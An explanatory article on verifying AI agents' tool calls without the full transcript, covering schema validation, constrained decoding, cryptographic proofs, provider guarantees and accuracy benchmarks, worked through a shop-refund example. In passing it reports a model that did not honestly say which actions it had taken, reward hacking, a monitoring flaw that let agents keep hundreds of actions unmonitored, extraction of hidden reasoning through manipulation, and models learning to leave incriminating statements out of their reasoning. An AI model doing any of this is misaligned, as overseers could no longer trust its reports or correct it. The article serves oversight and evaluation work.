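# Verifying AI agent actions without seeing the full transcript: format checks, cryptographic proofs, attestation and their limits

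## What does an overseer want to know about an agent's action, and why might the transcript stay closed?

An AI agent is a language model with access to software that lets it act, for example by looking up an order, sending an email or moving money. The model itself only produces text. To act, it writes a tool call, which is a message that names a function and supplies its arguments. Ordinary software reads the message, runs the function and returns the result to the model, which then writes its next step. A single customer request can take a dozen of these rounds.

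The transcript is the full record of such a run: the agent's starting instructions, the conversation, the reasoning the model wrote out, and every tool call and result. The operator runs the agent, holds this record and supplies evidence from it. The overseer has to judge what the agent did without having the full transcript. The overseer can be an auditor, a regulator, a business partner or another department of the same company.

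An agent's own account of what it did is poor evidence, even though asking for one is the easiest way to find out. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (Gopalakrishna, 2026) gives three reasons. Text that an attacker has planted in the agent's input (a prompt injection) can lead the agent to claim compliance falsely. Language models are unreliable at exact numeric checks. And a claim in prose isn't tied to a precise rule or version of a rule, so nobody can hold the agent to it later. An agent may also be dishonest. OpenAI scrapped the release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 partly because the model did not always tell users honestly which actions it had or had not taken, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

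### Hash functions and digital signatures

Evidence that does not require trusting the agent's own account usually relies on two cryptographic tools. The first, a hash function, turns data of any length into a short, fixed-length string that serves as a fingerprint. The same data always gives the same fingerprint, and with a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs that share one.

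A digital signature is a value that the holder of a secret key computes from a message. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature was made with that secret key, and the check fails if the message has changed.

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, tested both tools on a working agent whose replies came with a signed document containing a hash of the user's input and the reply. The signature check failed all 100 times they altered a random byte of the document, and the hashes failed to match all 100 times they altered the reply. Neither tool can detect a statement that was false before anyone hashed or signed it.

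### The refund

Take a shop whose customer-service agent can issue refunds. The shop runs the agent and is the operator; an outside auditor is the overseer. To pay a refund, the agent calls a function named `issue_refund` and supplies the arguments as a JSON object, which is a piece of text made of named fields and their values, laid out so that software can read it without guessing:

```json
{
  "order_id": "A-20417",
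  "amount_cents": 18450,
  "currency": "EUR",
  "reason_code": "damaged_item",
  "note": "Lid cracked on arrival."
}
```

A schema, a machine-readable description of the fields, requires the amount to be a whole number from 0 to 50,000, the currency to be one of three values, and the reason code to be one of six. It also allows an optional free-text note of up to 200 characters. The shop also requires that the customer confirmed the refund in the conversation, but this rule is not in the schema.

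The auditor has to judge this one call, a refund of 18,450 cents (184.50 euros). The call would look the same if the customer had asked for a replacement lid and the agent had refunded the money because that closed the case sooner. With the transcript open, the auditor could find the customer's message, or see that there was none, in a minute or two. But the auditor still couldn't tell from the transcript alone whether what the customer wrote about the lid was true.

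### Why the transcript stays closed

The most familiar reason to keep a transcript closed is that it contains personal data. A refund conversation can include a name, an address and sometimes a medical reason for returning something. The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, limits personal data to what a purpose requires (Article 5(1)(c)) and obliges companies to implement this limit through technical measures (Article 25). Gopalakrishna gives an example from finance in which a trading agent prepares an order for a retail client and a second agent has to establish that the order stays under the client's limit. The size of the order is personal data, and the second agent needs only a yes or a no, yet the usual practice is to send it the amount. The example is a demonstration, not a real incident, but this kind of exposure is common. Tool-call arguments are sent in plaintext, intermediate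 software logs them, and the audit log becomes a second store of the same sensitive values. An auditor who collected every transcript from the shop would create another such store.

Companies keep other parts of the record closed to protect commercial secrets. The system prompt, the instructions a company writes for its agent, can take months of work. Jin and colleagues call it unrealistic to expect developers to run their agents in the open for public audits, because those prompts are proprietary knowledge. The model's reasoning is even more sensitive. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on September 30, 2026, describes an organized attempt, going back to early July, to extract what the company calls protected reasoning, the model's internal record of working through a task. The people behind the campaign manipulated their exchanges with the model until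 it reproduced the reasoning, without breaking any encryption or entering a database.

OpenAI's objection is partly commercial and partly about safety, because a competitor or a criminal can use extracted reasoning to train a model with similar abilities but none of the safeguards. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* says users normally see final responses, tool interactions and summaries of the reasoning, while the exact reasoning stays hidden. In an internal test, the company reported, simulated attacks recovered hidden reasoning from GPT-6 Astra, as first protected, 54.0% of the time on average, and from the better-defended GPT-6.2 Astra only 0.2% of the time. If the shop rents a model on terms that hide the exact reasoning, even its own "full" transcript will lack that reasoning, so the shop cannot show it to an auditor.

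Security is another reason to keep a transcript closed, though it is hard to separate from secrecy. From July 21 to August 11, 2026, two nonprofits that study AI risk, METR and Redwood Research, each sent a researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers worked on devices that never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. The findings included a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, and a company would understandably not want a full description of it to circulate. AI companies also fear that visiting evaluators will carry proprietary information to rivals. Transcripts of agents working on internal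 systems can contain the same kind of detail as the report OpenAI withheld.

Outsiders therefore have to take some things on trust. OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they said they had not verified the fixes. The terms for a later round of outside assessments are similar. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask one of the assessors, Apollo Research, to redact confidential evidence behind its conclusions, though not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can say how a redaction affects those conclusions.

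Sometimes an overseer is allowed to read the transcripts but there are too many to read. If the shop's agent handles 3,000 refund conversations a day and a person needs two minutes for each, reading a day's transcripts takes 100 hours. AI developers face the same problem on a far larger scale and have machines do most of the reading. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes classifiers that inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) it generates and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. This monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power used by the work being monitored. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, other models then review the reasoning and tool use, investigative agents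 can go through the full transcript, and human responders receive only the cases that may need them. People at the company therefore judge most of what agents do without reading the transcripts, even though the company holds them all.

Developers also deliberately close part of the transcript during training. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader (often another language model) scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Many models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they act. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, sets out initial guidelines for the safety documentation that the company thinks should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, one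 guideline is that automated graders should not be able to see the model's step-by-step reasoning, to prevent models from evading chain-of-thought monitoring.

Suppose the refund agent, in training, writes "the customer hasn't confirmed, but nobody checks" and issues the refund anyway. A grader that reads this will give a low score. Training may then teach the model to wait for confirmation, or it may only teach the model to leave out the sentence. In the second case, the behavior is as bad as before and a monitor has lost its best clue. Withholding the reasoning from the grader removes the pressure to leave out incriminating statements, which keeps the reasoning informative for the monitors, who can still read it.

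OpenAI has accidentally let graders see models' reasoning during RL, but these incidents do not demonstrate that grading the reasoning makes it less useful to monitors. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports no clear reduction in how well monitors could use the reasoning afterwards, though OpenAI could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agreed with the analysis. OpenAI still aims not to grade the reasoning, as a precaution, because it expects damage "with enough CoT optimization pressure".

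A stated practice can fail without anyone noticing, so a company can sincerely tell an overseer that its graders never see a model's reasoning and be wrong. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes such a failure at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. A technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function, the part of training that turns behavior into a score. The error affected three models, Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and went undetected for a long time.

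A closed transcript makes an overseer's job harder. In March 2025 OpenAI researchers reported in *CoT Monitoring* that a GPT-4o monitor was much better at catching reward hacking (scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the task) when it could read an agent's reasoning than when it saw only actions and outputs. Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues warned in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that this advantage may be fragile, and OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable. The 2026 study measured this indirectly, by how well models do without written reasoning and how far they can control what they write in it, and it calls both measures imperfect. If its conclusion holds, checks on actions will matter more, even to overseers who can open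 the transcript.

### Six claims about one refund

When the shop tells the auditor that the refund "has been verified", it could mean at least six different things.

| Claim | For the refund of 18,450 cents | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The output has the right form | The amount is a whole number from 0 to 50,000, and the currency and reason code are on their lists | The order may have cost only 40 euros |
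| A shown field belongs to the record | The 18,450 that the auditor sees is the figure in the shop's stored call | The shop may have stored a false figure |
| A hidden field satisfies a rule | The amount, which the auditor does not see, is at most 50,000 | The payment system may have paid out a different amount |
| The stated check ran | A program that looks for the customer's confirmation processed this conversation | The program may have taken "ok, thanks" for a confirmation |
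| The record is true and complete | The stored call matches the payment, and no second refund is missing | The customer may never have agreed |
| The content is correct and the action permitted | The lid was cracked, 184.50 euros is the right sum, and the customer confirmed | Nothing that the shop's policy covers |

People confuse these because passing one sounds like passing the next. The mistake is easy to make with cryptographic proofs about hidden values. Such a proof concerns a value that the operator has fixed in advance with a commitment, a short string that fixes a piece of data without revealing it. Gopalakrishna points out that the proof cannot by itself establish that this value equals the one in the system it supposedly came from. For example, the shop could give a valid proof that a made-up number is below 50,000. Gopalakrishna regards this gap, rather than the computing power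 that proofs require, as the main limitation of the approach.

Proof that a check ran doesn't establish that the action was fine. Jin and colleagues built a system that proves that a particular safety filter ran on an agent's reply, but they warn against advertising this as proof of safety. One of the filters they used, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of the unsafe material in their test. A developer acting in bad faith could also study the filter, which has to be public for the proof to work, and look for a way around it.

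Completeness is easy to overlook because a missing record leaves nothing to inspect. With the monitoring flaw that METR and Redwood Research found at OpenAI, every action that reached the monitor could have been harmless while hundreds of others never reached it. Similarly, the auditor who sees one correct refund of 184.50 euros can't tell from it whether the agent paid the customer twice.

The auditor ultimately cares about the last row of the table. Someone who sees only the call can check part of it, since the limit of 50,000 cents applies to a number in a known field. But the call has no field for the customer's confirmation, which is somewhere in the conversation.

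## How does a format check work, and who has to run it?

A format check compares a structured output with a schema and returns a yes or a no. Developers usually write schemas for tool calls in JSON Schema, a language for describing JSON data. A schema in this language is itself a JSON document made of keywords, each of which imposes one kind of constraint. The shop's schema for `issue_refund` could look like this:

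```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "order_id": { "type": "string", "pattern": "^A-[0-9]{5}$" },
    "amount_cents": { "type": "integer", "minimum": 0, "maximum": 50000 },
    "currency": { "enum": ["EUR", "USD", "GBP"] },
    "reason_code": { "enum": ["damaged_item", "wrong_item", "late_delivery",
                              "not_received", "changed_mind", "other"] },
    "note": { "type": "string", "maxLength": 200 }
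  },
  "required": ["order_id", "amount_cents", "currency", "reason_code"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

`enum` limits a field to a fixed list of values, and `pattern` requires the order number to be an A, a hyphen and five digits. The note is optional because `required` doesn't list it. The last line forbids any field that the schema doesn't describe.

A validator is a program that takes the schema and a call and tests the call against each keyword. These are its results for the original refund and three faulty variants:

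| Call | Result |
|---|---|
| The refund of 18,450 cents for the cracked lid | Passes |
| The same call with an amount of 75,000 | `maximum` rejects it |
| The same call with the reason code `goodwill` | `enum` rejects it |
| The same call with `currency` misspelled as `curency` | `required` rejects it because `currency` is missing, and `additionalProperties` because `curency` is unknown |

JSON Schema allows undescribed fields unless the schema forbids them. If the currency were optional and the last line absent, the misspelled call would pass, and the payment system would use its default currency. Mistakes in the schema can also go unnoticed, because validators generally ignore keywords they don't recognize. A developer who types `maximun` gets a schema with no upper limit and often no warning.

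### Enforcing the schema while the model writes

A validator works on finished text. Constrained decoding applies the schema earlier, while the model is still generating. At each step a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one and appends it to the text. Constrained decoding takes away the tokens that would break the schema. Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, write the procedure as a short loop, which comes after some preparation:

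1. The software compiles the schema into an automaton or a grammar. An automaton is a set of states with rules for which characters may follow in each state. A grammar can also keep track of objects nested inside other objects to any depth. Some engines do most of this work during generation instead of beforehand.
2. From the current state, the software works out which tokens may come next. This list is the mask.
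3. It sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to one.
4. It samples a token, moves to the new state and returns to step 2. The mask permits the token that ends the output only when the object is complete.

If p(t) is the model's probability for token t, and the mask m(t) is 1 for a permitted token and 0 for any other, the new probability is p′(t) = m(t)·p(t) / Σ m(s)·p(s), where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose the format permits only EUR and USD, the agent has written `"currency": "`, and the model gives 60% to CHF (Swiss francs), 30% to EUR and 10% to USD. The mask removes CHF, which leaves EUR with 75% and USD with 25%. The output will contain a permitted currency even though the model's first choice was forbidden.

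Upper limits on numbers also become rules about characters. For a maximum of 50,000, the automaton permits a zero, any number of one to four digits that doesn't start with zero, any five-digit number that starts with 1 to 4, and 50000 itself. If an agent tries to write 75000, the mask blocks the last zero after 7500. With amounts in cents, the result can be a valid refund of 75 euros instead of an invalid one of 750 euros. Geng and colleagues describe a similar hypothetical case, in which blocking the comma in "89,000" leads a model to write "890000".

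Such interventions can help or hurt overall, depending on the model and the task. Geng and colleagues measured gains of about 3 percentage points with the best engine on three reasoning tasks. Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, found that enforcing a schema on small models raised validity from 61.5% to 100% but cut answer accuracy from 19.7% to 11.0%.

Computing time also varies by engine. On function-call schemas, Geng and colleagues measured about 15 milliseconds per token without constraints, 30 with the engine Llamacpp and 6 with Guidance. Guidance was faster than the unconstrained model because a schema often permits only one continuation, such as the name of the next field, and Guidance inserts that text without running the model. Another engine, Outlines, took about 3.5 seconds to compile a typical schema before generation could start.

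### Why the overseer can't rely on constrained decoding

Constrained decoding happens inside the software that runs the model. The refund call has the same characters whether a mask was active or the model wrote valid JSON without one. The auditor can't tell from the call whether the shop had the feature switched on, and must rely on the shop's claim about its own settings.

Validation needs only the text and the schema, so anyone who has both can do it in a fraction of a second. An auditor who has the call can run a validator to find out whether it matches the schema, regardless of how the model generated it.

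An auditor who doesn't have the call needs evidence that someone else validated it. This could be a signed statement from a party the auditor trusts or, with the methods described later, a proof that a hidden document parses correctly. The evidence has to identify the exact call and schema, for example by their hashes. Every JSON document is valid under the empty schema `{}`, so knowing that a call passed validation is useful only if the auditor also knows which schema was used.

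Enforcing a schema can also destroy information that validating would preserve. If the shop only validates calls, its log of rejections shows how often the agent tried to exceed the limit. A mask turns those attempts into valid calls, so the log stays empty.

Under constrained decoding, a field with only one permitted value carries no information. Suppose the shop adds a required field, `customer_confirmed`, and the schema allows only `true`. A validator would reject a call containing `false`, but constrained decoding would make the agent write `true` every time, even when the customer had refused. A field that permits both values would at least record what the agent claimed.

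### How much the engines enforced in January 2025

JSON Schema has many keywords, and an engine may support only some of them. Geng and colleagues collected 9,558 real schemas from public code repositories, function-call datasets and other sources, and tested six frameworks on most of them. They counted how many schemas each framework accepted, then checked the output with a separate validator.

| Framework | Valid output, function-call schemas | Valid output, hard schemas | Valid output among the hard schemas it accepted |
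|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 90% | 13% | 13% |
| Guidance | 96% | 41% | 69% |
| Llamacpp | 95% | 39% | 63% |
| XGrammar | 93% | 28% | 41% |
| Outlines | 95% | 3% | 6% |
| OpenAI | 89% | 9% | 100% |
| Gemini | 86% | Under 1% supported | Not reported |

The hard schemas have 100 to 500 fields each, far more than the shop's. The researchers ran the open-source engines on a small Llama model, while OpenAI and Google used their own models, so the rows aren't fully comparable. The test also generated only one output per schema, and one valid output doesn't prove that an engine would block every invalid one.

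OpenAI's system rejected 91% of the hard schemas but produced valid output for all those it accepted. XGrammar accepted 69% of them, and more than half of the resulting outputs were invalid. Geng and colleagues found the same pattern in the official JSON Schema test suite, which has 45 categories. XGrammar failed to compile schemas in only 3 categories but let invalid output through in 38. Guidance failed to compile schemas in 25 but let invalid output through in only one. An operator will notice if the engine refuses a schema, but if the engine accepts the schema and enforces only part of it, the operator may tell the auditor in good faith that the schema was in force.

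### What the providers guarantee in late 2026

These results are out of date because the providers have since changed what they support. In 2024, OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* reported that a new GPT-4o model with the feature scored 100% on the company's own schema-following tests, compared with less than 40% for an older GPT-4 model. The newer model also had extra training on schemas, so the constraint doesn't explain the whole difference. Anthropic released a public beta of its version in November 2025 and made it generally available in February 2026, according to its *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025).

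Developers can supply a JSON Schema for Google's Gemini models, as Google's *Structured outputs* explains. Google's *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* lists `minimum`, `maximum` and `additionalProperties` among the schema keywords the company has since added support for.

The guarantees still differ in ways that matter for the refund. The table draws on OpenAI's *Structured outputs* and Anthropic's *Structured outputs*.

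| Part of the refund schema | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Amount from 0 to 50,000 | Enforces it during generation, except on fine-tuned models | Doesn't enforce it during generation |
| Closed lists | Enforces them | Enforces them, but capitalization may differ |
| Optional note | Requires every field; the developer can permit `null` instead | Permits it, with at most 24 optional fields per request |
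| Note of at most 200 characters | Lists only `pattern` and `format` as string constraints | Doesn't enforce it during generation |
| No undescribed fields | Mandatory | Mandatory |

As a result, the shop can't send its schema unchanged to either company. OpenAI would return an error because the note is optional, and Anthropic would return one because of the numeric and length limits. Most of Anthropic's software libraries remove the unsupported limits and copy them into the field descriptions, where the model reads them as text. Some libraries then check the response against the original schema. If the shop's library doesn't, the limit of 50,000 cents is only an instruction that the model may not follow.

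With OpenAI, the shop would have to make the note required and permit `null`. An agent with nothing to add then writes `"note": null`, which the original schema rejects because `null` isn't a string. In both cases the schema that constrained the model's output differs from the one the auditor read, which is another reason to validate the final call against the original.

The guarantee may not cover every tool either. According to Anthropic's *Strict tool use*, developers set `strict: true` on each tool whose call arguments they want to constrain. Anthropic allows at most 20 strict tools per request and advises developers who run into its complexity limits to reserve the setting for critical tools. An operator can therefore truthfully say that its agent uses structured outputs even if the setting is off for `issue_refund`.

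The model often reaches the payment system through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for agent applications to connect to tools. The agent application is the client, and the tool's side of the connection is the server. According to Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the July 28, 2026 revision requires servers to validate all tool inputs. Servers that declare a schema for their results must follow it, and clients should check that they do. MCP calls these results "structured content", a term unrelated to constrained decoding.

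When a schema borrows parts of other documents, Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) tells implementers not to fetch those parts from the network automatically, and to reject the schema if missing parts prevent validation. Otherwise a validator could skip the missing part and leave a field with no constraint.

Whoever writes the software is responsible for meeting all of these obligations, and a successful reply from a server doesn't prove that the server validated anything. A user's post on Apple's developer site, *Xcode 26.3 MCP server output missing `structredContent`*, reports that the MCP server in Apple's programming tool declared a result schema but returned no structured content. This is one person's report, but a client that validated results would catch this fault. For the refund, a signed validation log would be stronger evidence if an outside payment company ran the server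 rather than the shop, because the shop is being audited.

When an MCP server rejects an argument, the client should pass the error to the model so that it can correct the call and retry. A valid refund call may therefore follow several rejected ones, and an auditor who receives only the final call won't see them.

### Valid calls that go wrong, and broken output

OpenAI advertises its feature with the words "No need to validate or retry incorrectly formatted responses", but lists exceptions in the same guide. The model may refuse a request for safety reasons, and the refusal might not follow the schema. A length limit or content filter may also cut a response short. Anthropic lists refusals and truncation too, and returns a refusal with the same status code as a successful request.

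Both companies flag these cases in data that accompanies the text, so the operator can detect them. An auditor who receives only the text has to rely on the validator. Truncated JSON normally fails validation because its closing brace is missing, but software that repairs broken JSON can hide the truncation. If the amount were the last field and the output stopped after `"amount_cents": 184`, a repair tool could add the brace and turn a refund of 184.50 euros into a valid one of 1.84 euros.

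Anthropic says the model may return a listed value with different capitalization, typically after a space, in a response that otherwise looks normal. A case-sensitive validator would reject `Damaged_item` if the listed value were `damaged_item`. Anthropic advises developers to ignore case when comparing such values, but then the auditor and the payment system must both do so, or they will disagree about which calls are valid.

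Disagreements of this kind are more dangerous when two programs extract different values from the same bytes. Suppose a call contains `amount_cents` twice, first as 18450 and then as 75000. The JSON standard recommends unique field names, but many parsers accept duplicates, some keeping the first value and others the last. If the validator uses the first and the payment system uses the last, the validator approves 184.50 euros and the payment system sends the customer 750 euros. The schema can't catch this because a validator normally receives the data after the parser has discarded one of the values. One such flaw in the database CouchDB, disclosed in 2017 as CVE-2017-12635, let users make themselves administrators by sending the field `roles` twice. One part of the software checked one copy, and another part granted permissions based on the other copy.

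Large numbers cause similar trouble. Many programs store numbers in a floating-point format that can't represent every whole number above about 9 quadrillion (2 to the power of 53). Such a program reads 9007199254740993 as 9007199254740992, so a shop with long numeric order IDs could refund the wrong order. MCP limits the whole numbers that clients copy into message headers to the range this format represents exactly.

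The July 2026 revision puts the tool's name in a header as well as in the body of the message, so that intermediate software can route calls without opening the body. But the two names could differ. A gateway might read `lookup_order` in the header and let the message through while the body calls `issue_refund`. According to Model Context Protocol's *2026-07-28 release candidate* (2026), servers reject requests in which the header and body name different tools.

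The shop can avoid most of these problems by using a parser that rejects duplicate fields, rebuilding the call from the values it validated, and sending only the rebuilt call to the payment system. The auditor should validate the rebuilt call too.

### Counting what the schema leaves open

Many different calls can pass the check. The schema permits 50,001 amounts, 3 currencies and 6 reason codes, or 50,001 × 3 × 6 = 900,018 combinations. That is about 20 bits, so twenty yes-or-no questions are enough to identify any one combination. The order number adds at most 17 more bits, but the auditor can compare it with a list of real orders.

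The note can carry far more information. If the agent uses only the 95 printable characters of basic English text, each character carries about 6.57 bits, and 200 characters carry about 1,314. But the schema limits only the note's length and accepts any Unicode character. There are more than 150,000 of these, so a 200-character note can carry over 3,400 bits.

An auditor learns more from a format check when the fields are restricted to closed lists and bounded numbers. When the first four fields pass, the auditor knows that this call is for a refund of at most 500 euros, dollars or pounds and gives one of six known reasons. When the note passes, the auditor knows only that it is text of no more than 200 characters. It could contain a description of a cracked lid, another customer's home address or an instruction for the next agent that reads the record. If the shop replaced the note with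 a list of 32 standard remarks, the field would carry 5 bits, and the auditor could read every possible remark in advance.

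## Is the content of a correctly formatted output correct?

Suppose the refund agent swaps two digits and writes order number A-20471 instead of A-20417. The wrong number is still an A, a hyphen and five digits, so the call passes the format check. If A-20471 is another customer's order, the shop pays the wrong person. Constrained decoding wouldn't prevent the swap, because the mask permits any digit in those positions.

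Researchers measure how common such errors are by scoring each output twice, first against the schema and then against a known answer.

### How often valid outputs contain wrong values

In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models a text, a question and a schema, and compared every value in the response with the correct one. They used 5,000 records based on Wikipedia passages, 209 on page images and 115 on recorded meetings. The models received the images and recordings as text, so the test didn't depend on how well they handle pictures or sound.

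The main measure, value accuracy, is the share of correct values that the response reproduces exactly and in the right field. A response that breaks the schema scores zero. The table shows the model with the highest value accuracy for each kind of source.

| Source | Best model | Followed the schema | Value accuracy | Every value right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | GLM-4.7 | 97.2% | 83.0% | 52.6% |
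| Page images | Gemma-4-31B | 99.5% | 67.2% | 11.3% |
| Meetings | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 23.7% | At most 0.9% |

GPT-5.4 followed the schema on text 99.97% of the time, but only 48.6% of its responses had every value right. In a test of three models on the meeting records, enforcing the schema during generation changed value accuracy by only −0.7 to +3.3 percentage points.

The scoring is strict. A model that writes "United States" where the answer key has "American" gets no credit, and neither does one that lists the right items in the wrong order. The researchers also estimate that about 3% of the text records contained errors before they corrected the ones they found, and they switched off reasoning in most models. The models' answers are therefore probably better than the scores suggest. But some errors are plain: in a meeting about a product for people aged 15 to 35, one model recorded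 the target age as "25 to 35". Exact matching is also the right standard for an order number or a refund amount. (The researchers are connected to the maker of one of the tested models, Interfaze-Beta, which came sixth overall.)

### Which errors a schema can remove

Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, tested five small models on 14 tasks such as reading a receipt or calling a function. Each model worked without constraints, with the automaton-based engine Outlines, and with the grammar-based engine XGrammar. Both engines raised the share of valid outputs to 100% for every model. The content scores also rose, except for the one model that already had a perfect score:

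| Model | Valid output, no constraint | Content score, no constraint | Content score, Outlines | Content score, XGrammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 92.9% | 87.1% | 92.9% | 94.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 78.6% | 77.1% | 92.9% | 98.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.6% | 77.7% | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| Phi-4-mini | 92.9% | 92.9% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 100% | 99.9% | 100% |

The engines fixed errors in which the model wrote the right value in the wrong form. On the receipt task, for example, two models wrote prices as text ("4.98" in quotation marks) instead of numbers. When the engine forced them to write numbers, the prices were correct.

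The engines couldn't supply a missing step. One task required a web search and then an email. Qwen3-0.6B called only the search function under all three conditions, and its output was valid because the schema required at least one call. Llama-3.2-1B with XGrammar made both calls, but the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." Chavan calls this a "hollow rescue". It still got full marks because function calls were scored only on whether the model had chosen the right functions and filled in the required arguments. The near-perfect scores in the table are therefore too generous. With only 14 tasks, a single failure also changes a model's validity rate by 7 points.

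*Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) also checked the arguments, using tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a public benchmark that compares the function and arguments in a model's call with the expected ones.

| Model | Valid calls, without and with the schema | Correct calls, without and with the schema |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% and 100% | 55.5% and 55.5% |
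| Mistral-7B | 100% and 100% | 54.5% and 54.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.5% and 100% | 52.0% and 57.5% |

Llama and Mistral already produced calls that matched the schema, so enforcing it did not improve their accuracy (0.0 points). Almost half of their calls matched the schema but were still wrong.

Qwen's accuracy improved with the schema, but passing the format check became weaker evidence that a call was correct. Out of 200 calls, the number of valid ones rose from 169 to 200 and the number of correct ones from 104 to 115, so the number that were valid but wrong rose from 65 to 85. The share of valid calls that were correct fell from about 62% to 57.5%. The schema had turned some errors that a validator would catch into errors that it would miss.

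Verma also gave the models requests that none of the available functions could handle, so the correct response was to call no function. Qwen did this in 91.5% of cases, Llama in 79.0% and Mistral in only 46.0%. In the shop, an agent that wrongly called a function would issue a correctly formatted refund that nobody had asked for.

The three models are fairly small, and Verma excluded a fourth because the scoring software couldn't read its calls. Verma used version 4 of the benchmark, but the notes don't include the version of the evaluation software or the list of test items, so nobody can repeat the test exactly.

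### Does forcing a format make the content worse?

So far, enforcing a schema has mostly left the content unchanged or improved it, but researchers have argued since 2024 over whether it can also make the content worse.

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) reported in *Let Me Speak Freely?* that format restrictions significantly reduced models' ability to reason, and that stricter restrictions generally reduced it more. On grade-school math problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 74.7% when the prompt asked for JSON and 49.3% when the prompt also specified a schema.

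One cause was the order of the fields. In a puzzle about joining the last letters of words, GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode (which forces valid JSON) put the answer before the reasoning in every response. A model writes from beginning to end, so reasoning that comes after the answer can't improve it.

On classification tasks, however, where the model picks from a list, JSON mode often matched or beat free text, and it clearly helped Gemini 1.5 Flash choose among 49 diseases. Choosing one of the shop's six reason codes is a classification task, but working out a partial refund for a damaged set requires arithmetic.

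In November 2024, the company .txt, which sells structured generation software, published a reply, *Say What You Mean* by Will Kurt. According to the blog post *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, the company argues that the results for one of the models, Llama 3 8B, came mostly from poor prompts, unfair comparisons and misuse of a language model to extract the answers. The company has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the blog post describes the reply as compelling.

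In the original results, Claude 3 Haiku's score on the math problems fell from 87.0% to 23.4% when the prompt specified a JSON schema, but about 60% of its JSON responses had parsing errors, which may explain part of the fall. GPT-3.5 Turbo had almost no parsing errors, so its loss is better evidence that the required format lowers accuracy. Under an enforced schema, the newer GPT-4o mini fell only from 94.6% to 91.7% on the math problems and gained 3 points on the letter puzzle.

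Later studies also disagree. *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) cites an analysis by Yuan and colleagues that found no causal effect of the format in 43 of 48 scenarios. But Ray found a large effect in a test that resembles the refund. A small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, had to turn 200 meeting requests into calls to a calendar tool. Every call was valid in both conditions, but the share that were correct fell from 91.5% when the prompt merely asked for JSON to 48.0% when the software enforced the schema.

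All 104 failures under the enforced schema included a wrong duration. In one, the user asked for a 30-minute meeting and the model booked 180 minutes. A format check alone would have scored both conditions at 100%.

Enforcement didn't hurt every small model that Ray tested. SmolLM2 became more accurate, because without enforcement much of its JSON was unusable.

### The request, the decoder and the length of the schema

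If a format does lower a model's scores, the cause could be the request for the format or its enforcement. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) attribute most of the loss to the request. They compared 72 combinations of model, task and format, using six models with public weights. The format had a significant effect in 39 combinations, and in 36 of those the effect already appeared when the prompt only asked for the format. On average, the request lowered scores by 3.9 points and enforcement lowered them by another 1.6. Three of the four commercial models they tested lost little or nothing when the prompt asked for a format.

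Verma reached the opposite conclusion from tests of three models on grade-school math. Asking for JSON raised two models' scores and lowered the third's by 3.4 points. Enforcing JSON lowered scores by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 for Llama-3.1-8B. Ray's calendar test also suggests that enforcement causes the drop, because the prompt asked for JSON in both conditions.

The two studies got opposite results even for the same model. Without enforcement, Qwen3-8B lost 6.6 points on average in Lee and colleagues' tests but gained 4.2 in Verma's. Lee and colleagues used harder problems, which may explain the difference.

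To write JSON, a model has to keep track of brackets, field order, types and quotation marks while it works on the problem. Fan hypothesizes that this bookkeeping competes with the reasoning, and that the competition matters only when the task is already near the limit of what the model can do.

Fan tested how a required output format affects accuracy on competition math. A long schema asked for the known values, the approach and each step of the solution, while a control prompt asked for the same analysis in ordinary prose. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 88.7% with a minimal prompt, 80.7% with the control prompt and 52.5% with the schema, so the longer instructions explain only part of the drop. The stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% in all three conditions.

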